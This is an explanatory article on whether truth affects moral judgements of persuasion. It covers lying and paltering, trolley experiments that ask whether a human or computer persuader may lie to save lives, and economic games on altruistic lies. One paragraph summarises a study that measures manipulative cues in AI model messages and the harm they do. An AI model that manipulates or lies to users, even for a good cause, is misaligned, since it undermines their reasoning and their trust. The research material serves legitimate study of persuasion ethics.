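# Whether truth matters in people's moral judgements of persuasion

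## Truth, validity, sincerity, content and outcome

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them. Advertisers, doctors, campaigners, parents and computer programs all do it. Observers often judge whether the persuader acted acceptably or is an honest person. They may base that judgement on whether the words were true, the cause they served, or their consequences. These tend to go together, since lies often serve bad causes and end badly, so they have to be separated to find out how much truth matters by itself.

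### The two acts in persuasion

When a doctor urges a patient with high blood pressure to start a new tablet, the doctor is the persuader and the patient is the persuadee. An observer can judge both what the doctor says and what the patient does as a result.

Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, drew this distinction for a study of persuasive machines. They noted that earlier ethical work had mostly examined the action the persuader wants the other person to take. They examined the message instead, asking participants to answer yes or no to a question that ended "is it morally acceptable that he/it use these words?" Someone can think that the patient should take the tablet and still object to how the doctor persuaded him to take it.

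Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction between process harm and outcome harm in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Manipulation does process harm by undermining a person's reasoning, and does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the researchers counted the manipulative cues in an AI model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how well the manipulation worked, so measuring one harm is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

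### What the doctor says

Suppose the tablet is good for most people, and the doctor recommends it by saying, "None of my patients has reported a side effect." The claim is about past patients, so it could be true or false without changing the tablet's effect on this patient.

Truth value is whether a claim matches the facts, whatever the speaker believes. Truthfulness, or sincerity, is saying only what one believes to be true. A lie is untruthful, but it need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, so the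 statement is true, but the prisoner has still lied because he believed it was false.

The doctor's one sentence can fall into any of these categories, depending on the facts behind it:

| Version | The facts | Is the claim true? | Does the doctor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | No patient has reported a side effect | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | One patient told a nurse, who never passed it on | No | Yes |
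| Lie | Three patients told the doctor they felt dizzy | No | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | The doctor remembers a complaint, but it concerned another drug | Yes | No |
| Misleading with the truth | Only two patients have had the tablet, and both started yesterday | Yes | Yes |

In the misleading version, the doctor hopes the patient will infer a long, clean record. Philosophers also call this paltering. It matches the honest version in truth value and sincerity, and differs only in the false belief the doctor means to create. Whether misleading is morally better than lying is disputed. If the doctor lies for the patient's good, she tells a prosocial lie, a lie meant to benefit someone other than the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such lies as full lies because the speaker still intends to deceive.

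Validity is a different property that belongs to arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. Suppose the doctor says, "No tablet I prescribe has side effects; I am prescribing this one; so it has none." This argument is valid even if she is lying, but it is unsound if the first premise is false. Now suppose she says, "None of my patients has reported a side effect, so you cannot have one." The premise may be true, but the inference is bad. The patient may still have no side effects, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

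Most medical advice is inductive and does not aim at validity. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* explains inductive reasoning as reasoning whose premises are supposed to provide some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A thousand patients without side effects would give a new patient good grounds for confidence, while two would give hardly any.

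Some researchers use these words loosely. Guerini and colleagues use "validity" to mean truth value and describe lies as invalid arguments. When they report that validity affects moral judgement, they are referring to whether the persuader's claim is true.

### Content and outcome

Content is what a message advocates and the kind of appeal it makes. The doctor could give medical reasons, or tell the patient that his children will be proud of him or that he will never forgive himself if he has a stroke. Any of these appeals could go with a true claim or a false one.

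The content of a message can steer people even when every word is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear the equivalent 10% fatality rate. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the survival figure manipulates the patient, partly because some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason and others as trickery or as pressure. A finding that people dislike appeals to guilt is therefore about content, and may have no bearing on truth.

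Outcome is what happens, or what someone expects to happen, because the persuadee is persuaded. The patient's blood pressure may fall, or he may have a severe allergic reaction, and either can follow any version in the table. If he ignores the advice, there is no outcome in this sense, though the doctor may still have lied. The distinction between expected and actual outcomes also matters, because an observer may forgive the doctor for a reaction that nobody could have foreseen.

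### The verdicts that studies collect

"Moral judgement" covers several questions. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, sorts the answers into evaluations (how bad was it?), norm judgements (is it permissible?), judgements of wrongness, and blame. Malle treats character separately, as an inference from the event to the person. Someone observing the doctor could judge whether her words were acceptable, how much blame she deserves for an allergic reaction, and whether she is a good person. They could also judge whether the patient should trust what she says next time, which is partly a prediction.

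*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) measured how much people's moral judgements depend on which question they are asked. Participants read stories that varied in whether a person believed an act would cause harm, wanted the harm, and caused it. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner either burns a hand or happens to let go in time. Separate groups rated wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained, and interactions and error made up the rest.

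| Verdict | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These stories are about physical injury, and the relevant belief is that an act will hurt someone, not that a claim is false. Still, they give some reason to expect that a lucky or unlucky result will affect how much people blame a persuader more than whether they think the words were wrong to say.

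People can judge the same act differently depending on whether they are asked if it is "permissible" or "wrong". Malle describes an experiment about a runaway trolley that someone can switch to another track, saving several people at the cost of one life. In one group, 65% called switching permissible. If "morally wrong" meant the opposite, about 35% of a second group should have called it wrong, but 49% did. People mostly explained their answers about permissibility by good or bad consequences, and their answers about wrongness more by norms and mental states. This seems to conflict with Cushman's finding that outcome hardly affected permissibility. A plausible explanation is that everyone knows the consequences of switching in advance, whereas Jenny's partner lets go by chance. However, other studies that Malle reviews found almost no difference between ratings of wrongness, blame and impermissibility.

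People can also judge an act differently from the person who does it. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review an experiment in which participants thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing to be right. Kupfer and colleagues explain that judgements of character help people predict how someone will behave in other situations. An observer could likewise find the doctor's well-meant lie acceptable but stop believing her.

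### Judging by consequences and judging by rules

Psychologists explain such verdicts using two principles from moral philosophy. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues define utilitarianism as the principle that an option's moral status depends on its consequences, and deontology as the principle that it depends on whether the option is consistent with moral norms. Consequence-based evaluation follows the first principle and rule-based evaluation follows the second. An honesty norm, for example, is a rule that forbids lying or deceiving whether or not it causes harm in the particular case.

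When a lie does good, as when the doctor lies about side effects and the tablet prevents a stroke, an observer who judges by consequences approves and one who applies an honesty norm objects. If a true and sincere argument leads to a dangerous reaction, the doctor hasn't broken the honesty norm, though he or she might have broken another rule, such as one against exposing patients to needless risk. An observer who judges by actual results disapproves, while one who judges by expected results disapproves only if the doctor should have foreseen the danger.

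People who judge persuasion by its consequences may still care about truth, however, because a lie can cause harm later. A patient who discovers the lie, for example, may avoid doctors for years. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of truth therefore has to make sure that participants are not assuming later harm that the story doesn't mention.

An observer's judgement of a single helpful lie cannot show which kind of evaluation they use. Someone who accepts the lie may care a great deal about the patient's health or very little about honesty. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes the same problem in trolley dilemmas, where saving the larger number always means breaking the norm against killing. People high in psychopathy choose the sacrifice more often than others do. Gawronski and Ng doubt that such people care more about general welfare, and think it more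 likely that causing harm bothers them less. Trolley dilemmas also usually require action to serve the greater good and inaction to follow the norm, so a general reluctance to act can be mistaken for respect for the norm.

To fix this, they write each dilemma in four versions. The action does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and a norm either forbids it or demands it. They use the pattern of answers to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for inaction. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the method needs a substantial number of participants to reject the choice that norms and consequences both favour, in the versions where the two agree. They argue that such answers depend on ambiguity about which norm applies or which result is worse. An apparent difference in values could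 then be a difference in how people read the story. The same worry applies to any experiment on lying in which participants may doubt that the lie helps.

### Reading a two-by-two table

Researchers can cross truth with outcome in the same way. In a factorial design they pair every level of one factor with every level of the other. Suppose four groups of observers each read one version of the doctor's story and rate her words from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the false versions she knows that the claim is false. The ratings are invented:

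| | Patient benefits | Patient is harmed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| False claim (lie) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | 5.25 | 2.75 | |

The University of Groningen's *Interpreting the Results of a Factorial Experiment* defines a main effect as the effect of one factor averaged across the levels of the other. The main effect is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 points for truth and 5.25 − 2.75 = 2.5 points for outcome.

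Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In *Factorial ANOVA*, Crump calculates the interaction as a difference between differences. Truth adds 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 points when the patient benefits and 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 points when he is harmed. The interaction is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 point, so these observers care more about truth when the patient is harmed. If participants answer yes or no, the same subtraction works on the percentages who say yes.

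The invented table shows effects of both truth and outcome. Its two rows would be identical if observers judged only by the consequences for the patient's health, since outcome would then have a large effect and truth none, and its two columns would be identical if they applied only an honesty norm.

The two points for truth combine the effects of truth and sincerity, because the false claim is also insincere. Adding a third row for an honest mistake, a false claim that the speaker believes, would separate the two effects. If observers rated an honest mistake at 5.8 when the patient benefits, falsehood would account for only 0.2 of the 1.5-point gap in that column, and insincerity for the other 1.3.

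Averages can also hide an effect completely. Suppose observers rate the true claim at 4 whatever the outcome, but rate the lie at 5 when it helps and 3 when it harms. Both claims average 4, so the main effect of truth is zero, even though truth makes a one-point difference for each outcome, in opposite directions. Opposite preferences among people cancel in the same way. If half the observers rate the true claim two points above the lie and the other half rate it two points below, the averages are equal, although nobody is indifferent. The trolley experiments on persuasion produced nearly equal averages for lies and true arguments, but those averages alone cannot show whether truth mattered to the people who answered.

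## Trolley experiments on the acceptability of lying to persuade

In a trolley dilemma, psychologists usually ask whether someone should sacrifice one person to save several. Guerini and colleagues added a persuader who urges the sacrifice, and asked whether the persuader's words were acceptable. They expected participants to accept a true argument more often than a lie, but participants accepted the two about equally often. The researchers still concluded that truth is one of the criteria people use to judge persuasion. This conclusion can be consistent with the finding, because some participants may prefer the true argument and others the lie, and these preferences can cancel out in the average.

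### The dilemmas and the messages

In the bystander dilemma, a trolley is heading for five workers, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. The catastrophe dilemma also involves pushing a large man, but this time to stop a train carrying a dangerous virus from hitting a bomb. The explosion would start an epidemic that kills half the world's population.

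In the footbridge story, a man called Alex is standing next to the large man when a voice shouts to him over an intercom. The voice belongs either to a stationmaster or to an intelligent computer surveillance system. It tells Alex to push the man because the trolley is heading for five people, and then continues in one of four ways:

- **Argument:** the man "will die but his body will stop the trolley" before it reaches the five.
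- **Positive emotion:** the same argument, plus "you will become an hero".
- **Negative emotion:** the same argument, plus a warning that if Alex does not save the five, he will feel guilty for the rest of his life.
- **Lie:** the man's weight will set off an electronic system that stops the trolley, and he cannot die from a fall of this height.

The participants were 124 psychology students at a university in northern Italy, who received credits. Their average age was about 21, and 94 were women. Guerini and colleagues randomly assigned each student to the human or the computer persuader. Every student then judged all twelve combinations of dilemma and message, so each judged both lies and arguments.

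In the yes-or-no question about the words, the researchers reminded students that the persuader wanted to save the five and knew that one person would die. They also asked the students to put aside doubts about whether the stories were realistic, as they would when watching a fantasy film.

### How often participants accepted each message

Students said yes 43% of the time overall. The table gives the share who accepted each message.

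| Message | Bystander | Footbridge | Catastrophe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60% | 43% | 65% | 57% |
| Lie | 62% | 40% | 61% | 55% |
| Positive emotion | 44% | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| Negative emotion | 23% | 22% | 29% | 24% |
| Average | 47% | 35% | 46% | 43% |

The two-point gap between the argument and the lie was not statistically significant. Students accepted both significantly more often than the appeal to positive emotion, which they accepted significantly more often than the appeal to negative emotion. They also accepted persuasion significantly less often in the footbridge dilemma than in the other two.

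The emotional appeals allow the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because in the footbridge story each one repeats the argument and adds a single thought. Promising Alex that he will be a hero lowered acceptance by 8 points in the footbridge story, and the equivalent messages lowered it by 16 points in the bystander dilemma and 34 in the catastrophe. Warning him about guilt lowered it by 21 points in the footbridge story, 37 in the bystander dilemma and 36 in the catastrophe. Replacing the argument with a lie never changed acceptance by more than 4 points.

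Guerini and colleagues did not ask students for their reasons, so the following explanations are guesses. Some students may have seen the warning about guilt as bullying. Others may have found it misleading, since Alex might also feel guilty for the rest of his life if he pushes a man to his death. The promise of heroism gives Alex a selfish reason to kill someone, which may have seemed especially out of place when half of humanity was in danger. Whatever the reasons, the size of the drops shows that content can matter a great deal even when the factual claims stay the same.

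The acceptance rate for the argument in the bystander dilemma is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by persuader gives 69% for one group and 62% for the other, but a separate table gives 60% for both groups together, which is impossible because a combined figure cannot be lower than both of its parts. A misprint of 69% for 59% would explain the discrepancy. A combined figure of 60% also matches the paper's average of 47% for the bystander dilemma, whereas the roughly 65% implied by the printed breakdown would give 49%. If the higher figure were correct, acceptance of the argument would be about 3 points higher than acceptance of the lie, instead of 2 points lower.

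Whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no significant difference. Average acceptance was 40% in one group and 45% in the other, and the effect of the persuader did not vary significantly with the dilemma or the message. Guerini and colleagues suggest that people judge the persuasive act more than whoever performs it. However, with roughly 60 students in each group, the margin of error on the difference for any single message could be as much as 18 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a double standard for machines, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Later studies compare the two more directly.

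### How the researchers inferred that truth mattered

The claim about truth comes from a second analysis of the same answers, which looks at how individuals differ and which answers tend to occur together. For example, if students who accept a lie in one dilemma also tend to accept lies in the others, they may share an attitude that cannot be seen in the averages.

Guerini and colleagues used categorical principal component analysis, which summarises many questions with a few composite scores. It works as follows:

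1. Arrange the answers in a table with 124 rows, one for each student, and 12 columns, one for each question.
2. Turn the answers into numbers. Linting (2007), in *Nonparametric inference in nonlinear principal components analysis*, explains that the method chooses numbers that allow the components to account for as much of the variation as possible. With only two answers there is little to choose, since any two numbers give the same result, apart from the sign, once each column has been standardised.
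3. Find a weighted sum of the columns that varies as much as possible between students. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a student's standardised answers and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, the student's score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. This score is the first component.
4. Find another weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first component and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. This is the second component.
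5. Calculate the correlation between each question and each component, known as the question's loading. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that question's answers that the component accounts for.
6. Look at which questions load on each component, and decide what the component represents.

The last step is a matter of interpretation. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate it with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. All nine load in the same direction on the first component, so it represents overall size. On the second, the three length measurements load in one direction and the six height and width measurements in the other, so it represents an aspect of shape. Which end of each component is positive is arbitrary.

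The students' answers produced a similar pattern. Eleven of the twelve questions had loadings of 0.31 to 0.70 on the first component, and the exception was the argument in the footbridge dilemma. Guerini and colleagues interpret this component as a general willingness to accept persuasion. The loadings on the second component were:

| Message | Bystander | Footbridge | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
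| Lie | +0.706 | +0.589 | +0.492 |
| Argument | −0.483 | −0.456 | −0.336 |
| Positive emotion | −0.353 | −0.412 | near zero |
| Negative emotion | near zero | near zero | near zero |

All three lies are at one end of the second component and all three arguments are at the other. Guerini and colleagues infer that this component captures how a message's truth value affects students' verdicts. On this basis, they state in their abstract that "truth-conditional reasoning" is a significant dimension of moral judgement.

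The second component has the lies on one side and the arguments on the other, which is evidence that individual students reacted to lies in a fairly consistent way across the three dilemmas. Some of its loadings had to be positive and others negative, because it must be uncorrelated with the first component, on which nearly every question loads positively. But the method did not require them to separate lies from arguments.

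Squaring and adding the loadings shows that the first component accounts for about 25% of the variation in students' answers, and the second for 16% to 19%. The second component explains students' reactions to the lies better than their reactions to the true arguments. It accounts for half of the variation in verdicts on the bystander lie (0.706² = 0.50), but only 11% to 23% of the variation in verdicts on the arguments.

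The negative emotional appeals are harder to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation. They contain the same true claims as the arguments, so they should load alongside the arguments if the component measured reactions to truth, but their loadings are close to zero. Guerini and colleagues call these messages "truth-conditionally neutral", but nothing in their wording makes them less true than the argument. The loadings would fit equally well if the component reflected how students felt about telling Alex that nobody would die. The researchers describe this analysis as mainly exploratory and report no significance test for the component.

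### How equal averages can hide opposed groups

In this example, everyone in two samples of 100 people judges one argument and one lie. The numbers are invented, but they match the average acceptance rates of 57% and 55%.

| Verdict | Opposed sample | Indifferent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the argument | 42 | 2 |
| Accepts only the lie | 40 | 0 |
| Accepts both | 15 | 55 |
| Accepts neither | 3 | 43 |
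| **Total accepting the argument** | **57** | **57** |
| **Total accepting the lie** | **55** | **55** |

In the opposed sample, nearly everyone distinguishes between the messages, with 82 people accepting one and rejecting the other. Their preferences almost cancel out, because 42 favour the argument and 40 favour the lie. In the indifferent sample, only two people distinguish between the messages.

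Guerini and colleagues do not publish this kind of cross-table, so readers cannot count how many students accepted only the lie or only the argument. The second component does not provide these counts, because it describes the variation left after accounting for general acceptance. Two messages can load at opposite ends of it even if students who accept one message are no less likely than their peers to accept the other.

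The published loadings allow a rough check. Multiplying two questions' loadings on each component and adding the products gives an estimate of the correlation between the answers. For the argument and the lie in the bystander dilemma, the estimate is:

(0.314 × 0.400) + (−0.483 × 0.706) = 0.126 − 0.341 ≈ −0.22

In the catastrophe dilemma, the same calculation gives 0.214 − 0.165 ≈ +0.05. For the footbridge dilemma, the paper omits one small loading, but the estimate must lie between about −0.37 and −0.17. All three estimates are approximate because they leave out the remaining components.

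A correlation of −0.22 is much weaker than the −0.66 in the invented opposed sample. Combined with the acceptance rates for the bystander dilemma, it would mean that about 28% of students accepted only the argument, 30% only the lie, 32% both and 10% neither. About 58% would then have given different verdicts on the two messages, compared with 48% if the verdicts had been unrelated. The estimated opposition therefore amounts to about ten extra students in every hundred, and there may have been no opposition in the catastrophe dilemma.

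The study therefore supports a limited version of the claim that truth matters. On average, students were as willing to accept the lie as the argument. Some consistently leaned towards the lies and others towards the arguments, though probably not strongly enough to form two opposed groups.

The paper reports that strategies in the "validity domain" were more acceptable than emotional ones. This domain includes lies as well as arguments, and students preferred both to emotional appeals. The term could lead readers to think that the finding is only about true messages.

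### The American study

In 2016, Stock, Guerini and Pianesi summarised a second, very similar experiment in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*. They recruited 237 people in the United States through crowdsourcing and controlled the mix of ages and genders. They cite the full write-up only as a manuscript, and their summary doesn't include acceptance rates for individual messages.

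According to the summary, the experiment confirmed most of the earlier results, including the ranking of the strategies and the high acceptability of lies. Neither age nor gender affected the results. Stock and colleagues conclude that the findings are at least partly independent of culture. The replication makes it less likely that the results were specific to young Italian psychology students, but two Western countries are a small sample of the world's cultures.

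A factor analysis, which also summarises many answers with a few underlying scores, produced three dimensions that together accounted for 69% of the variation. They represented people's general attitude to persuasion, their attitude to the truth value of the message, and their attitude to the circumstances. The researchers then used these dimensions to sort participants into three clusters:

| Share of sample | Attitude to persuasion in general | Other preferences |
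|---|---|---|
| 33% | Strongly negative | None reported |
| 38% | Neutral | Favourable to lies and to the footbridge case |
| 29% | Very positive | Favourable to plain argument and to the footbridge case |

This looks more like the opposed sample, since two thirds of the participants fall into either the cluster that favours lies or the one that favours argument. However, cluster analysis divides people into groups even when their attitudes vary smoothly. The researchers also used the truth dimension to form the clusters, so it is unsurprising that the clusters differ on it. The percentages do not show how many people accepted a lie and rejected the matching argument, but they do suggest that a preference for lies is not confined to a few unusual participants.

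Participants in the second experiment were also asked about persuasion by machines in the abstract, and 81% agreed that it was morally unacceptable to them. This attitude had no detectable effect on their verdicts in the specific stories. Stock and colleagues call it a "prejudice" and argue that it does not affect how people judge real persuasive systems.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If 81% of the sample objected to machine persuasion, only about 45 people did not, and a comparison with such a small group could miss a difference of 15 points. Participants may also have been thinking of different things when answering the two kinds of question. Someone who objects to machine persuasion may have advertising or politics in mind, and can consistently make an exception for a warning that saves five lives. The result shows that a general survey question is a poor guide to verdicts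 on emergencies, but not that the general objection is mistaken or would disappear in everyday cases.

### What the lie changes besides truth

Both experiments compare a true argument with a lie, but the two messages also differ in content. Alex would act on the argument knowing that he was killing a man to save five others, whereas he would act on the lie believing that his push would hurt nobody. A student who accepts one message and rejects the other could be responding to the falsehood or to what Alex believes he is doing.

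A student who accepts only the lie may think lying is kinder because it spares Alex a terrible choice, or may expect the lie to work better. The story ends before Alex responds, so students have to imagine whether he pushes the man. Most people would probably be more willing to push the man if they thought he would survive. A student who judges by consequences could therefore prefer the lie because it gives the five workers a better chance, even though the number of lives at stake is the same with either message.

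A student who accepts only the argument may object to lying in general, or specifically to tricking Alex into killing someone, which is much more serious than most lies. The lie is prosocial in that it helps the five workers, but it also takes away Alex's chance to refuse to kill. A student who rejects this lie might still accept a harmless one told for the same purpose.

Students may also have found it difficult to judge the messages separately from the act they urged. Anyone who thinks pushing the man is wrong has a reason to reject every message urging Alex to do it, which may be why acceptance was lowest in the footbridge case. The first component could then partly reflect students' views about killing one person to save several, rather than a general attitude to persuasion.

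### The liability hypothesis

Guerini and colleagues found that the choice of dilemma affected judgements of persuasion less than it affects judgements of the deed itself. In earlier research, 77% to 90% of people approved of diverting the trolley and only 10% to 27% approved of pushing the man. In their own experiment, the average approval rates for persuading someone to do these things were 47% and 35%. They suggest that persuasion is less acceptable overall, and varies less between dilemmas, because a persuader leaves some of the responsibility to the person who acts, whereas someone who diverts a trolley takes full responsibility for it.

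Stock and colleagues later applied the same idea to lies. A persuader who tells Alex the truth leaves him to decide whether to kill, whereas one who deceives him keeps all the responsibility, because Alex does not know what he is doing. If observers disapprove of passing on responsibility, they may count this in the liar's favour, which would help explain why they judged lies to be as acceptable as arguments.

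According to this explanation, observers hold a deceived person less responsible than an informed one, and for that reason find the persuader's words more acceptable.

Research on blame gives some support to the claim about the deceived person. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, asked 90 people in the UK about a man who instructs another man to attack a woman, who dies. Participants held the attacker, who knowingly carried out the harm, slightly more responsible than the instigator. Expressed as shares of 100, the ratings were 54 for the attacker and 46 for the instigator on blame, and 58 and 42 on causing the death. In later experiments in the series, people blamed the attacker less when the instigator strongly intended the harm.

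*Manipulating morality*, by Phillips and Shaw, reports an experiment using a story in which a government causes a food shortage, and hungry workers raid a village and kill people. The government causes the shortage by accident in one version and to provoke the attack in the other. In the second version, the workers are closer to the deceived Alex, because they do not know that someone is steering them. Average blame for the workers was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was planned, although their own situation and actions were the same.

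Neither experiment supports the claim that taking on responsibility makes a persuader's words more acceptable. Phillips and Shaw found that blame for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27 when it had planned the attack. They also cite research in which people blamed someone less for acting selfishly through an intermediary. If that holds for persuasion, observers should be more lenient towards a persuader who leaves the deed to Alex, whereas the liability hypothesis predicts that they will be harsher. Blame and acceptability are different judgements, so the hypothesis could still be right, but it would need separate evidence. All these studies also concern harm without any benefit, unlike a push that saves five lives.

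The trolley results give the hypothesis little support. If observers value a lie because it relieves Alex of responsibility, the lie should have its greatest advantage over the argument when the deed is most disturbing. But in the footbridge case, 40% of students accepted the lie and 43% accepted the argument. Perhaps the benefit to Alex and the wrong of deceiving him both grow as the deed becomes more disturbing, and cancel each other out. The experiment cannot test this, because every lie in it removes Alex's responsibility.

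### Emotion, validity and extreme cases

The design treats argument, positive emotion, negative emotion and lie as four versions of a single factor, so no message is both false and emotional. The results therefore cannot show whether truth matters more when a persuader appeals to feelings. Observers might tolerate a calm lie but condemn one that also threatens Alex with lifelong guilt, or they might object so strongly to the threat that the lie makes no further difference. The findings about emotion apply only to emotional appeals added to true arguments.

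Guerini and colleagues use "validity" to mean truth value, so their findings have no bearing on whether people care about good reasoning. The reasoning in the lie is no worse than in the argument. If pushing the man really would stop the trolley without killing him, Alex would have an excellent reason to push him. To study validity in the logical sense, they would have needed a message with true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

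The experiments also never separate falsehood from insincerity. Students are told in the question that the persuader knows one person will die, so the false message is always a lie rather than an honest mistake.

Finally, the stories are extreme. Alex has no time to check what he hears, and he has no later relationship with the persuader in the story that the lie could damage. The near-equal acceptance of lies and arguments may therefore hold only in emergencies where lives depend on a single sentence.

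### An experiment that would isolate truth

A better experiment would keep the message the same and change the facts behind it. Suppose a stationmaster tells Alex, "I have just spoken to the driver, and the brakes have failed. Divert the trolley! It will kill one man, but it will save five." The brakes have failed in every version, and Alex always knows that one man will die. Only the claim about the conversation varies:

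| Version | What happened before the message |
|---|---|
| True claim | The stationmaster spoke to the driver |
| Honest mistake | The stationmaster spoke to a mechanic and took him for the driver |
| Lie | The stationmaster spoke to nobody and learned about the brakes from a control panel |

Alex hears the same words and has the same reason to act in all three cases, so differences in content or persuasiveness could not explain the judgements. The honest mistake case would separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of insincerity.

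Researchers could then add a sentence about guilt to half of the messages, so that emotion varies independently of truth. They could also vary the ending, so that either the trolley changes track and the five survive, or the lever jams and they die. Three versions of the claim, two kinds of appeal and two endings would make twelve stories.

Two further messages would test the liability hypothesis. In one, the stationmaster falsely tells Alex that the side track is empty. The hypothesis predicts that observers will find this lie more acceptable than the lie about the driver, because only this lie relieves Alex of responsibility. In the other, the stationmaster tells the truth and adds that he alone will answer for the death. If people approve of persuaders who take responsibility, this statement should make a true argument more acceptable too.

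Researchers should also ask participants whether Alex ought to divert the trolley, how likely he is to obey, and how responsible each person is. The answers would show whether participants' judgements of what is said to Alex really reflect their views on diverting the trolley or their predictions about whether he will obey.

Finding out whether opposed groups exist would require each participant to judge matching true and false claims in several stories, and the researchers to publish the cross-table. Several stories are needed because people sometimes answer inconsistently. If 57% of participants accepted one claim in a pair and 55% accepted the other, and their answers were unrelated, about half would give different verdicts on the two claims. Only participants who favour the same kind of claim across stories have a stable preference.

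The experiment would also need more people. If each participant judged only one story, it would take about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 57% to 47%. Some of the stories should be about everyday persuasion, such as a doctor recommending a tablet, to find out whether people are as tolerant of lies when nobody's life is in immediate danger.

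## Experiments that separate honesty from its consequences

In the trolley stories, the lie and the true argument served the same good cause, and participants accepted them about equally often. In ordinary life, lies often benefit the liar at someone else's expense, so people who say they hate lying may really hate selfishness. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) pointed out that earlier researchers could rarely tell these two attitudes apart, because they had mostly studied lies told for personal gain, such as cheating on taxes. Levine and Schweitzer instead used a game in which a lie could help the person who believed it.

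### The Number Game

One player, the Sender, learns a number from 1 to 5 that a random number generator has supposedly picked. The number is always 4. The Sender tells a second player, the Receiver, which number came up, and is free to lie. The Receiver then chooses a number. Both players' pay depends on whether the Receiver chooses 4, but the Receiver doesn't know the amounts and has no information except the Sender's message. The Sender knows that most Receivers choose the number in the message.

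In the first experiment, if the Receiver chose 4, the Sender earned $2 and the Receiver earned nothing. If the Receiver chose any other number, the Sender earned $1.75 and the Receiver earned $1. A Sender who lied instead of telling the truth therefore gave up 25 cents so that the Receiver would gain $1. Levine and Schweitzer call this an altruistic lie, meaning a prosocial lie that costs the liar something.

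Each of the 196 participants read about one Sender, who had told either the selfish truth or the altruistic lie, and rated that person from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Selfish truth | Altruistic lie |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | 4.30 | 5.03 |
| Benevolence | 3.98 | 5.36 |
| Honesty | 5.06 | 3.50 |

Participants noticed the lie and rated the liar as less honest, but still thought the liar was the better person. The two Senders differ in generosity as well as honesty, so honesty may still have mattered to participants, but giving someone a dollar outweighed the lie.

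### When chance decides the outcome

The second experiment, with 211 participants, added a payment scheme that reversed the incentives. Under this scheme, telling the truth cost the Sender 25 cents and earned the Receiver a dollar, so Senders could also tell altruistic truths and selfish lies.

The researchers also separated what the Sender intended from what happened. Senders expected the computer to deliver their message 75% of the time and the opposite message otherwise. A Sender might lie to help the Receiver, but the computer could send the truth instead and leave the Receiver with nothing. There were eight groups, based on whether the Sender lied, what the Sender intended and what the Receiver got. To keep the groups even, the computer actually delivered the opposite message half the time.

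Outcome had no detectable effect on ratings of moral character, so the researchers combined the groups that differed only in outcome. Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, give the four resulting averages:

| | Altruistic intention | Selfish intention | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5.59 | 4.31 | 4.98 |
| Lie | 4.80 | 3.16 | 3.97 |
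| Overall | 5.21 | 3.71 | |

Lying lowered the rating by 1.01 points and selfish intentions by 1.50. The penalty for lying was 0.79 points when the Sender meant well and 1.15 when the Sender was selfish, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the altruistic liar only half a point higher than the selfish truth-teller, a difference that was barely significant.

Lying did about two thirds as much damage to the Sender's reputation as selfishness did. This result doesn't support the researchers' claim, in Wharton's interview about the research, *Is Every Sin a Lie?* (2014), that "people actually don't care that much about deception". The ratio depends on the stakes. Intention might have counted for much less if the Receiver had stood to gain a cent, or much more if the gain had been a thousand dollars.

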